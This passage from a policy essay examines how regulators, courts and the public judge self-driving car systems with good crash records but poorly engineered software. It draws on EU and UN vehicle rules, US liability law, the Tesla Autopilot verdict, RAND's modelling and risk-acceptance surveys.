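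Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858 addresses that problem by letting a company seek approval for a technology that is incompatible with existing rules. The company must explain why the technology is incompatible, and describe its effects on safety and the environment and the measures that keep protection at least equivalent to what the rules provide. It must also present test results that prove this equivalence.

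The national authority can then grant a provisional approval, which is valid only in its own country, though other countries may choose to accept it. EU-wide approval needs authorization from the European Commission. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later.

Tesla applied for approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) through the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. Part of the system fell under UN Regulation 171, which covers supervised driving systems. Tesla sought exemptions for behavior the rules did not yet allow, such as lane changes initiated by the system while the driver's hands were off the wheel. In late 2025, it argued that changing the software to fit the existing rules would make it less safe. It cited as evidence more than a million kilometers of its own testing on roads in 17 European countries and demonstrations for regulators. The RDW examined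 the system on a test track and on public roads for about a year and a half, and approved it for the Netherlands in April 2026.

A million kilometers is about 620,000 miles, far short of the 3.9 million injury-free miles that the rule of three requires for a comparison with American drivers. People also supervised the test cars. The RDW must therefore have relied largely on other evidence, such as track tests, technical documents and checks on whether the system keeps drivers attentive. Outsiders can't easily judge how strong that evidence was, because authorities don't normally publish the files behind an approval.

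Under Article 39, "equivalent" means equivalent to the protection that existing rules would give, so the Dutch approval doesn't mean that Tesla's software drives as safely as a person. The approval covers a car with an attentive driver, and Tesla could not use it to remove the driver.

Still, the decision is important for the stack objection because Tesla's system uses an end-to-end model and cameras without lidar, two of the features that engineers criticize most. A European authority examined the system at length and approved it for the road. An unconventional stack evidently does not rule out approval by itself, at least when a driver remains responsible.

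### Results and process together

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 begins with a test of how a car drives, which requires it to be capable of traveling autonomously "safely and legally". Ministers must also set safety principles that aim for authorized vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard is stricter than the average-driver benchmark used in most crash comparisons, and harder to measure.

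The British test also requires a vehicle to drive legally, so illegally passing a stopped school bus would count against the company even if the taxi hit nobody.

The Act also requires each authorized vehicle to have a company that is legally responsible for how it drives. The company must be of good repute, have sound finances and be able to meet its continuing obligations. The government must monitor how the vehicles perform after authorization, and it can suspend or withdraw permission. A good crash record would help a company show that its cars are safe, but would not excuse it from the other requirements. In 2025 the government announced that the full system would start in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from the spring of 2026, so it has not yet applied the Act's full test to a difficult case.

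United Nations rules, which many countries apply but the United States does not, combine results and process in more detail. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that drive on motorways while the driver does something else but stays ready to take over. One requirement concerns another car that cuts in front at a lower speed. The system must avoid a collision if the time left before impact, measured when the other car crosses into the lane, is more than

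v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in meters per second. The 6 is a firm braking rate in meters per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before the car reacts and the brakes take full effect. If the other car is 10 meters per second slower, or about 22 miles an hour, the system must avoid any collision that is more than 1.18 seconds away. It makes no difference to this requirement whether a neural network or a page of C code applies the brakes.

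Under the same regulation, the authority's auditors also examine how the company identified hazards, what its design does when a part fails and how it manages safety throughout development. They can refuse approval if they find these inadequate, even when the car has passed every track test.

A broader UN regulation would extend this approach to driverless systems. A working group endorsed the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's main forum on vehicle rules for a vote in June. The draft requires a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, tests on tracks and real roads, and reports on how the cars perform in service.

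The consequences of the inspector's report in the opening case would therefore vary widely from place to place. NHTSA would need to link the findings to a danger on the road. An auditor applying the UN approach could refuse the system because most of its software has no written safety requirements, and the company could not overcome that objection by citing its good record over 200 million miles. The UN approach is closer to the duty reading, although its main justification comes from the risk reading. A few days of track tests can't reveal rare dangers, and a new model has no record to examine, so the authority needs some evidence about how the company works.

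That justification is weaker once a company has a long record, except for dangers the record doesn't cover. None of these systems has a clear rule for reducing what a company must document as its record grows. A regulator could reasonably be flexible about documentation for common crashes but strict about failures that could affect many cars at once.

### What a court asks after a crash

A court usually considers software only after someone has been hurt, to decide whether the company should pay for the injury. American courts mainly hear two kinds of claim in these cases.

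In a design-defect claim, the injured person argues that the product itself was unsafe. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of American law that many state courts follow, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. If a driverless taxi hits a stopped truck because its neural network failed to recognize the truck, an injured passenger could argue that an independent checker with lidar would have braked in time. The company couldn't defeat that claim by showing that its taxis crash 80% less often than human drivers, because the passenger is comparing the taxi with one that has the checker.

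The company could reply that the alternative would also cause harm. If the checker would prevent ten injuries a year and cause two by braking unnecessarily, it looks like a reasonable alternative, but not if it would cause twelve. The *Restatement* accepts this kind of defense, so fleet data can matter a great deal when they show the effects of the disputed design.

Courts in some states apply a different test and ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Florida's Supreme Court adopted this test in 2015 and does not require the injured person to prove that a better design existed. Under this test, a jury can find against a company without judging its code.

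In a negligence claim, the court judges the company's conduct. Under a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, a company is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a checker for the whole fleet costs $2 million and removes a 5% chance of a $100 million disaster, leaving it out is negligent, since the expected saving is $5 million. Poor engineering practice matters more here than in a design claim, because it is evidence of how much care the company took.

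Breaking an engineering standard rarely decides a liability claim. ISO 26262 and MISRA C are not American law, so a jury can treat a breach as evidence of carelessness and still find for the company. Following a standard is not a complete defense either. Judge Learned Hand held in a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios that a whole industry might be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The injured person must also connect the breach to the crash. A program's 80,000 rule violations shouldn't decide the case if none of them affected the brakes on the day of the crash.

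The Oklahoma trial over Toyota's throttle was largely about software. The jury heard Michael Barr's evidence about the code and awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. But Barr also explained how the software could have caused that crash, so the verdict is not a precedent for liability based on bad code alone.

A good overall record is also only one piece of evidence. Courts sometimes let a company show that a product had few similar accidents, if people used it in similar conditions. This can help show that a risk was small or hard to foresee. It doesn't show that the product worked properly on the day of the crash, and the crashes other people avoided don't compensate the person who was injured.

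The most important recent verdict on driving automation was against Tesla. In 2019 a Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's older supervised system, went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver was looking for a phone he had dropped. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put two-thirds of the blame on the driver and one-third on Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

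The plaintiffs' case against Tesla was largely that it let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, did too little to keep them attentive, and encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla replied that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator, and that no car at the time could have prevented the crash. The jury didn't have to decide whether Autopilot users crash less often than other drivers, and its verdict was not a judgment on Tesla's code. Two California juries had found for Tesla in other Autopilot cases in 2023.

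Damages suit a system with a good record and a real fault better than a ban does, because people can still use the safer cars and the company has to pay for the injuries it should have prevented. The sums can be large enough to make a company change its design. A verdict of $243 million would come to about $1.20 for every mile driven by the fleet in the opening case. But courts can award damages only after the harm, so the threat of them gives less protection against a rare disaster that could bankrupt the company responsible.

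A new European product liability directive will make the quality of software more important in court. It treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. The directive also helps injured people who would struggle to prove what went wrong because the system is so complex. Companies therefore have a reason to keep good logs if nobody can explain their software.

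### Has anyone refused a system for its stack alone?

In public cases, no authority appears to have refused a driving system solely for poor software engineering while accepting that its crash record was good. California restricted Waymo over how its cars behaved and suspended Cruise over a crash and missing video. NHTSA asked comma.ai for evidence before the comma one had any record. The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved an end-to-end model.

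This is weak evidence about what regulators would do in the opening case, because hardly any of them have faced it. Their response to a company that matched Waymo's record with cameras alone and no independent check would be much better evidence.

However, authorities have kept ordinary cars off the market because of how companies built the electronics. Since July 2024, new cars sold in the EU have had to meet UN cybersecurity rules, which include an audit of how the carmaker manages the risk of hacking. The rules apply to a model even if hackers have never made it crash. Porsche stopped selling its gasoline-powered Macan in the EU because updating the car's electronics to comply would have cost too much.

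The United States has gone further by banning some automated-driving software because of who wrote it, regardless of how well it is written. Beginning with model year 2027, Commerce Department rules prohibit the sale of connected cars whose automated-driving software comes from companies with close ties to China or Russia. The department is concerned that a foreign government could use the software to collect data or take control of the cars. Even a perfect crash record does not exempt a company, since a fleet could drive safely for years before a government decided to interfere with it.

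## Ethical arguments for and against refusing a safer system, and what surveys find

The bans on insecure cars and on Chinese and Russian driving software guard against dangers that crash records don't measure. Some critics also object to a badly built system even when its danger is known to be low. We can test that view by imagining a system whose level of danger nobody disputes.

### A system with a known injury rate

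Suppose a regulator knows that the taxis in the opening case will have 0.8 injury crashes per million miles from now on, compared with 4 for human drivers. The figure applies to this exact software on these streets and includes every crash that a hidden bug, a hard winter or a hacker will cause.

The inspector's report then can't change the estimate of total harm, because the 0.8 already includes the crashes that the missing checker makes more likely. Raising the estimate would count those crashes twice. A better stack might have achieved 0.6, but the actual rate is still 0.8.

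Anyone who still wants to refuse the system needs a reason other than the amount of harm. They might argue that the company behaved recklessly, that the wrong people bear the risk, that nobody can be held responsible for the crashes, or that approval would encourage worse companies.

Even when the total harm is known, the software stack can be evidence of how that harm is distributed. Many people would consider injuries from one rare disaster worse than the same number spread over many years, and an inspector could help find out which to expect by examining the stack.

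No real system meets the supposition. Even Waymo, whose injury rate is well measured, keeps changing its software and has a short record on deaths, and nobody knows how often a fleet-wide failure or an attack would happen. A critic can therefore answer almost any ethical argument for acceptance by saying that the true risk is uncertain. That is often a good answer, but it belongs to the risk reading, so better evidence could defeat it.

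### What refusal costs

If human drivers take over the trips, refusing the fleet in the opening case means about 640 more injury crashes per 200 million miles. The victims are easy to overlook because nobody can name them in advance.

Jonathan Slotkin, the neurosurgeon whose op-ed Schneier quotes, sees crash victims at work. He points out that crashes killed more than 39,000 Americans in a single year and are the second leading cause of death for children and young adults. He compares the situation to a medical trial that doctors stop early, and writes, "When an intervention works this clearly, you change what you do."

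In RAND's 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They projected road deaths in 500 possible futures, which differed in factors such as how quickly people bought the cars and how quickly the cars improved. In the model, waiting never saved lives in the long term. At best, total deaths were similar, and at worst, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

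RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two possible futures for the United States. In one, self-driving cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. The cars are about 90% safer by 2035, do 80% of the country's driving by 2060, and have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on near perfection and the cars go on sale in 2040. People adopt them faster, but the cars have saved only 580,000 lives by 2070.

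Nobody could buy such a car in 2020, but that doesn't affect the argument. The argument requires knowing how safe the cars are, and Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to determine this. The study therefore applies better to the hypothetical case, where the system is known to be safer than human drivers, than to most real ones.

It also assumes that the cars improve as they drive. On roads with 40,000 deaths a year, self-driving cars that did all the driving would save 4,000 lives a year if they were 10% safer than human drivers and 36,000 if they were 90% safer. Most of the benefit comes from the improvement, so the argument is vulnerable to the objection that the software stack is hard to repair. If a company can't find out why its cars crash, the cars may never get from 10% to 90% safer.

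Kalra thought the best threshold for allowing the cars was probably somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. She didn't recommend allowing them as soon as they passed the average driver, because she thought a public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry. Her husband co-founded the self-driving company Nuro, though RAND says this didn't influence the report.

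Brad Ideas' *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, a blog post from when Waymo had driven about 10 million miles, takes the reasoning further. It imagines a test car 80 times as deadly as a human driver, which kills 100 people in its first 100 million miles. If that testing brings mature robocars forward by a year, and they replace a trillion miles of human driving, 2,000 people die in that year instead of 12,500. Even counting the 100 people killed in testing, this would save 10,400 lives.

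The post instead argues for "aggressive development with reasonable prudence", which means taking risks that speed up the work and avoiding needless ones. If a safer method costs more money but takes no more time, the company should pay for it. So even someone who cares only about the number of deaths has a reason to demand a checker that the company could add without slowing the work.

The harm from refusing a system also depends on what replaces it. If another company can serve the same trips with a well-built stack and the same injury rate, refusal leads to almost no additional injuries. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes a criterion that allows for this. The criterion, known by the French acronym GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), compares a new system with existing ones. Under this criterion,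 once safe driverless taxis are common, a new system has to be at least as safe as they are, even if it already beats human drivers.

Some writers think human drivers are the wrong comparison. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard", and Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. They may be right, but a city can build safer crossings and allow driverless taxis too. Their argument applies equally to taxis with excellent software, so it isn't a reason to reject a taxi because its software is poor.

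### Recklessness

Someone who drives home drunk and hits nobody has still done wrong. A company that launches self-driving taxis without written safety requirements or an independent checker has arguably also done wrong, even if the taxis turn out to be very safe, because it put people in danger without good reason to believe it wouldn't hurt them.

*Ethical Implications* (Vincent, 2018), a student paper on Tesla's Autopilot, bases a similar argument on the software engineers' code of ethics, which requires engineers to "ensure adequate testing, debugging, and review" of their software. Vincent concludes that Tesla broke this rule by releasing unfinished software to customers, although the company reported one death per 320 million miles against a national figure of one per 86 million. Those figures are weak evidence about the software because Autopilot is a supervised system, but whether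 Tesla broke the rule doesn't depend on the death rate. However, Vincent also writes that responsibility should be assigned in whichever way saves the most lives, so a good enough safety record might excuse the breach.

The argument that the company was reckless to launch the system is convincing, but punishing the company is a separate decision from stopping its cars. A fine would penalize the people who took the risk, while a ban would mostly harm people who would then be hurt by human drivers. The comparison with drunk driving also doesn't hold after the launch. A court takes away a drunk driver's license partly because the next trip may kill someone, but the regulator in the hypothetical case knows that the car's next trip is safer than one with a human driver.

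The company may still be wrong to keep leaving out a cheap precaution. Suppose a checker would cut the rate of injury crashes from 0.8 to 0.6 per million miles. Over the next 100 million miles, driving without it would cause 20 avoidable injury crashes, and the fact that human drivers would have caused more doesn't excuse them. But taking the taxis off the road while engineers build the checker would cause 320 additional injury crashes if human drivers covered those miles instead. The regulator should set a deadline for adding the checker and let the taxis keep driving in the meantime.

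The argument is much weaker when the missing practice would not have prevented any harm. If written requirements would leave the injury rate at 0.8, it is hard to say whom the company wrongs by not having them. A pedestrian could complain, perhaps rightly, that the company didn't care enough, but more care would not have made the pedestrian any safer.

### People who did not choose the risk

A self-driving system can lower the average risk while raising the risk for some people. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that self-driving cars replace all others and cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 are children in school-zone crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that have just run red lights. He expects that the public would be outraged despite the 30,000 lives saved, and thinks the outrage would be justified.

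In another of his examples, people rich enough to ride in robotaxis face no risk, while the risk to pedestrians triples. American drivers killed 7,522 pedestrians in 2022, so pedestrian deaths would rise to about 22,600 a year. Total traffic deaths would fall by more than 40%, but about 15,000 more pedestrians would die each year so that other people could travel safely.

Koopman doesn't expect either outcome, but the examples show that a better average isn't enough. Both fleets are unacceptable because of whom they kill, not because of the quality of their code. A regulator can check the crash record for this problem by calculating separate rates for each group. Waymo's injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists are far below the human benchmark, so its passengers haven't gained at the expense of those groups.

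Safety is harder to check for small groups. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes with pedestrians, one of them involving a wheelchair user. A driverless fleet has seven, three of them involving wheelchair users. Injury crashes with pedestrians are down 93% overall, but those involving wheelchair users have tripled, and the numbers are too small to rule out chance. An inspector could help by checking how many wheelchair users appear in the training data.

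Robotaxis can also affect people who are not involved in a crash. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, report that San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Eleven were around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. That might be an unfair burden, but some concentration is to be expected because the district is also one of the busiest for emergency calls.

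The objection that people never consented is hard to sustain when the risk falls for every group. Pedestrians never agreed to share the street with driverless taxis or with drunk drivers, and refusing the taxis leaves them in more danger. According to *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026), a 2018 study found that pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favorably than regular drivers did.

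### Constraints instead of an average

Koopman concludes that regulators should replace the single average with a list of constraints. A system must have no higher crash rates than comparable human-driven cars, avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver, shift no substantial risk onto any group and have no unresolved safety defects. It must obey traffic laws except for good reason and never drive in a way that would get a person's license revoked. The company must follow the industry's safety and security standards, and the service must not make transportation as a whole more dangerous, for instance by drawing passengers away from buses. A system must meet every constraint to be acceptable, but it doesn't have to be perfect.

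Only the requirement to follow industry standards is directly about how the company builds its software, and Koopman calls that requirement controversial. The others are mainly about how the cars drive and whom they affect. In the opening case, the inspector's findings would mean that the company fails the industry-standards requirement, but it might still meet the others.

Koopman compares the constraints to air and water, since no amount of extra air helps a person who has no water. The analogy fits the schoolchildren case, because saving adults doesn't make up for killing children, but it fits engineering standards poorly. If an undocumented system avoids someone a human driver would have hit, that person loses nothing for lack of better documentation. Treating the standard as absolute would mean accepting 640 injury crashes to avoid breaching it, which seems far too many. A regulator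 could keep the requirement and still give the company time to meet it.

Koopman's approach also rules out some systems with well-built software. He imagines a fleet that drives as well as an average 18-year-old. Regulators might find no defect that would justify a recall, yet the roads could become more dangerous as the fleet spread.

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". Koopman and Widen propose broadening the standard's terms, but the existing definition already makes how much risk is acceptable a moral question, which the engineers who apply the standard can't answer by themselves.

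### Answering for a crash

People who have been injured usually want to know why. If a neural network caused a crash and its developers can't say what went wrong inside it, the company may be able to offer money but not an explanation. Someone could reasonably object to living among machines that nobody can hold to account, even if they are safer than human drivers.

Human drivers often explain very little about a crash. A driver who says "I didn't see her" hasn't explained why they failed to look. Investigators can use a driverless car's logs to find out what its sensors recorded, whether it detected the person and when it braked, which is more than they usually learn from a driver's memory. Koopman suggests judging each crash by whether the car could reasonably have avoided it. Investigators can often determine this without understanding the car's neural network.

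Society can also hold the company responsible even if no one finds the cause. A company could lose its permit for reckless driving, just as a person can lose their license. Koopman notes that it is unclear how to count violations when thousands of cars have, in effect, the same driver. If a hundred cars each run one red light, that might deserve the same response as one person running a hundred red lights.

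The accountability argument supports requiring companies to keep good logs, allow independent investigation and be able to pay compensation. A regulator has a much better reason to reject a system if the company refuses to meet these requirements than if it can't fully explain its network.

In *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, written for Scientific American after the Cruise crash, the transportation engineer Steven Shladover argued that developers should give regulators "provable and explainable evidence" of safety, add explicit guardrails to their learned software and submit a safety case for approval before deployment. But he proposed safety cases, along with audits, for a period when there wasn't enough data to regulate performance precisely. That reason for requiring them weakens once a company has a safety record, and much of it would no longer apply to a system that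 statistically beats human drivers.

### The example it sets

Approving one badly built system could encourage others. If companies learn that a good safety record excuses poor engineering, they may skip careful engineering, launch early and hope their systems turn out to be safe.

Suppose ten companies do this. One has 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, like the fleet in the opening case, and the other nine have 8, twice the human rate of 4. Each drives 5 million miles before the regulator can tell them apart. The nine bad fleets cause 180 more injury crashes than human drivers would have, while the good one prevents 16. The regulator then approves the good one, and people remember it as evidence that the inspectors were too cautious.

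This is the best of the arguments for refusal, because the harm it describes is real and isn't included in the known injury rate of the approved system. It is still an argument about total harm, but across all companies instead of one. It depends on a prediction about how other companies will respond, and a regulator should weigh that prediction against the 640 injury crashes that refusal would cause.

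A regulator can also avoid setting the example while keeping the safe taxis in service. It can require inspections and small supervised trials before any launch, and judge established fleets mainly by their records. It would then have to fine companies that skipped the inspections or trials heavily enough to make skipping them unprofitable. If the law allows no such penalty, the case for refusal is stronger, since a ban may be the only way to make other companies take the rule seriously.

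### The comparison with medicines

To get FDA approval, a drug company has to show in trials that its drug works and that the benefits outweigh the risks, but it doesn't have to explain how the drug works. American doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder since 1970, and researchers still disagree about why it helps. By the same reasoning, regulators could approve a neural network based on its results, even if nobody can explain how it works.

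But the FDA also inspects drug factories, and a factory can fail even if its pills have harmed nobody. American law treats a drug as adulterated if the company didn't follow good manufacturing practice, even if the drug itself is fine. This looks like a precedent for objecting to a self-driving system because of its software stack.

Drug factory inspections check that the pills patients take match the few batches tested in trials, because the trial results apply only if the factory makes the same thing every time. Software companies don't have this problem, because every car can run an identical copy, but their product changes through updates. The closest equivalent to a factory inspection is therefore a check on how the company reviews, tests and distributes its updates, whatever language or model it uses. A retrained driving model is more like a new molecule than a new batch, and a drug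 company would need new trials for a new molecule.

Even for medicines, the rule about factories has exceptions. The FDA sometimes lets a company with manufacturing violations keep supplying a drug because a shortage would harm patients more.

Opponents of driverless cars use medicine as an example too. Schneier quotes a critic who co-wrote *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book* and who argues that regulators would surely have halted a drug trial after as many deaths as self-driving cars have caused. The critic adds that a drug company can't excuse those deaths by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. Several readers replied under Schneier's post that trials do work roughly like that. Researchers expect some patients to die, and compare deaths among patients who did and didn't receive the drug.

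The readers are right about the statistics, but the Green Book makes a fair point about procedure. Drug trials have stopping rules and outside experts who watch the results, and the patients have agreed to take part. Brad Ideas also points out that "Drugs don't kill people who don't take them," whereas a car can kill people who aren't riding in it.

Slotkin's comparison to ending a trial early because a drug works also supports approving only the system that was tested. Waymo's record is no more a reason to approve another company's stack than one drug's trial results are a reason to approve a competitor's drug.

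### How safe people want the cars to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. They asked one group whether various rates of death and injury from human-driven cars were acceptable, and another group about the same rates from self-driving cars. They compared the rates that equal shares of the two groups would accept. On this measure, people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

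Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and got a similar answer for deaths. Half of them would accept one death a year per 100,000 people from human-driven cars, but only about one per 450,000 from self-driving cars. For injuries, the required ratio averaged 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

The researchers also asked 120 young Koreans about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. Their willingness to ride averaged 5.6 on a ten-point scale. Another group gave an average human taxi driver 6.0, which was not significantly different. This suggests that five times as safe is enough for many people. A smaller improvement might also be enough, but the researchers didn't test a taxi that was two or three times as safe.

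Measured by injuries, the fleet in the opening case is five times as safe as human drivers, and Waymo's reported figure is about 5.6 times. Both would meet the demands of respondents in these surveys, at least for injuries.

Americans seem harder to persuade. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with a combined 4,566 people. In the first, only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, the threshold in RAND's most permissive policy. This may be partly because people overrate their own driving. The typical respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

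The third study tested that explanation by telling half the participants that most people overestimate their own driving. Their self-ratings fell from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and they demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars hardly changed. Overconfidence therefore can't be the whole explanation. Across the study, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers on average, but would accept a human driver who was safer than 68%.

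More recent polls show that many Americans don't want to ride in driverless taxis. YouGov (2025) asked 1,002 adults to choose between taxis of equal cost and convenience, and 78% chose a human driver while 9% chose a driverless taxi. CoMotion's *Robotaxis' public opinion problem* cites a 2026 survey by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report in which 42% remained opposed even if assured that the taxis were 100% safe. Some of them may not believe such an assurance, and others presumably object to something besides crashes, though the figure doesn't show what.

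Familiarity with self-driving cars may reduce worry about their safety. InsideEVs reports that in the same survey, 56% of women in areas with Waymo service worried more about the technology's safety than about harassment or assault by human drivers, compared with 69% of women elsewhere. But Waymo chose which cities to enter, and people there may already have differed from people elsewhere before the service arrived.

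### How people judge a machine's mistakes

Liu and colleagues told 292 Chinese students that a taxi had exactly average safety. Students who imagined a self-driving taxi trusted it less than those who imagined one with a human driver (5.4 against 6.4 out of ten) and found the risk less acceptable (4.7 against 5.4). A study of 273 Korean students gave similar results. Lower trust explained the difference in risk acceptance better than fear did.

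In earlier research, Liu and others found that people judge a crash more severely when a self-driving car is involved. But Awad and co-authors found that when a driver and an automated car both make a mistake, people blame the driver more.

Part of the explanation may be that people resent a safety device that does harm. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff in which people wanted larger punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. Some participants also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. They accepted nearly twice the total risk to avoid being harmed by something meant to protect them. Companies that advertise driverless cars as lifesavers may provoke the same reaction when one kills somebody.

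None of these experiments tests the objection to the software stack, because they compare machines with people rather than good software with bad. To test it directly, researchers could tell all participants that a self-driving taxi has 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, tell half of them that an inspector found serious faults in its software, and ask everyone how many crashes they expect the following year. If those told about the faults expected more crashes, they would be rejecting the crash rate they had been given, and their objection would be about risk. If they expected the same number and still wanted to ban the taxi, their view would be close to the duty reading.

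### Why opinion doesn't settle the question

Taken literally, the survey answers would rule out ordinary cars too. South Korea's actual rate of road deaths was more than eight times what half of the Korean respondents said they would accept from human drivers, and China's was about 90 times what half of the Chinese respondents said they would accept. People in both countries keep driving, so they accept more risk in practice than they say they would in surveys. Liu and colleagues also warn that people find very small probabilities hard to judge, and say that their proposed risk levels aren't ready for regulators to use.

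Most of the survey questions are also about whether people would ride in a driverless car, rather than whether the cars should be allowed. Someone who would never ride in a driverless taxi can still think that others should be free to, just as someone who is afraid of flying may not want airports closed. Even if a majority did want a ban, the people human drivers would injure as a result could still ask for a better reason than the majority's discomfort.

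Public opinion also matters because self-driving taxis can't prevent injuries if people won't ride in them, and the backlash Kalra feared could keep much better cars off the road for years. People who share the streets with the taxis are also entitled to a say in which risks their city allows. Their government can reasonably require the cars to be safer than the average human driver, provided it tells voters how many more people are likely to be hurt during the delay.
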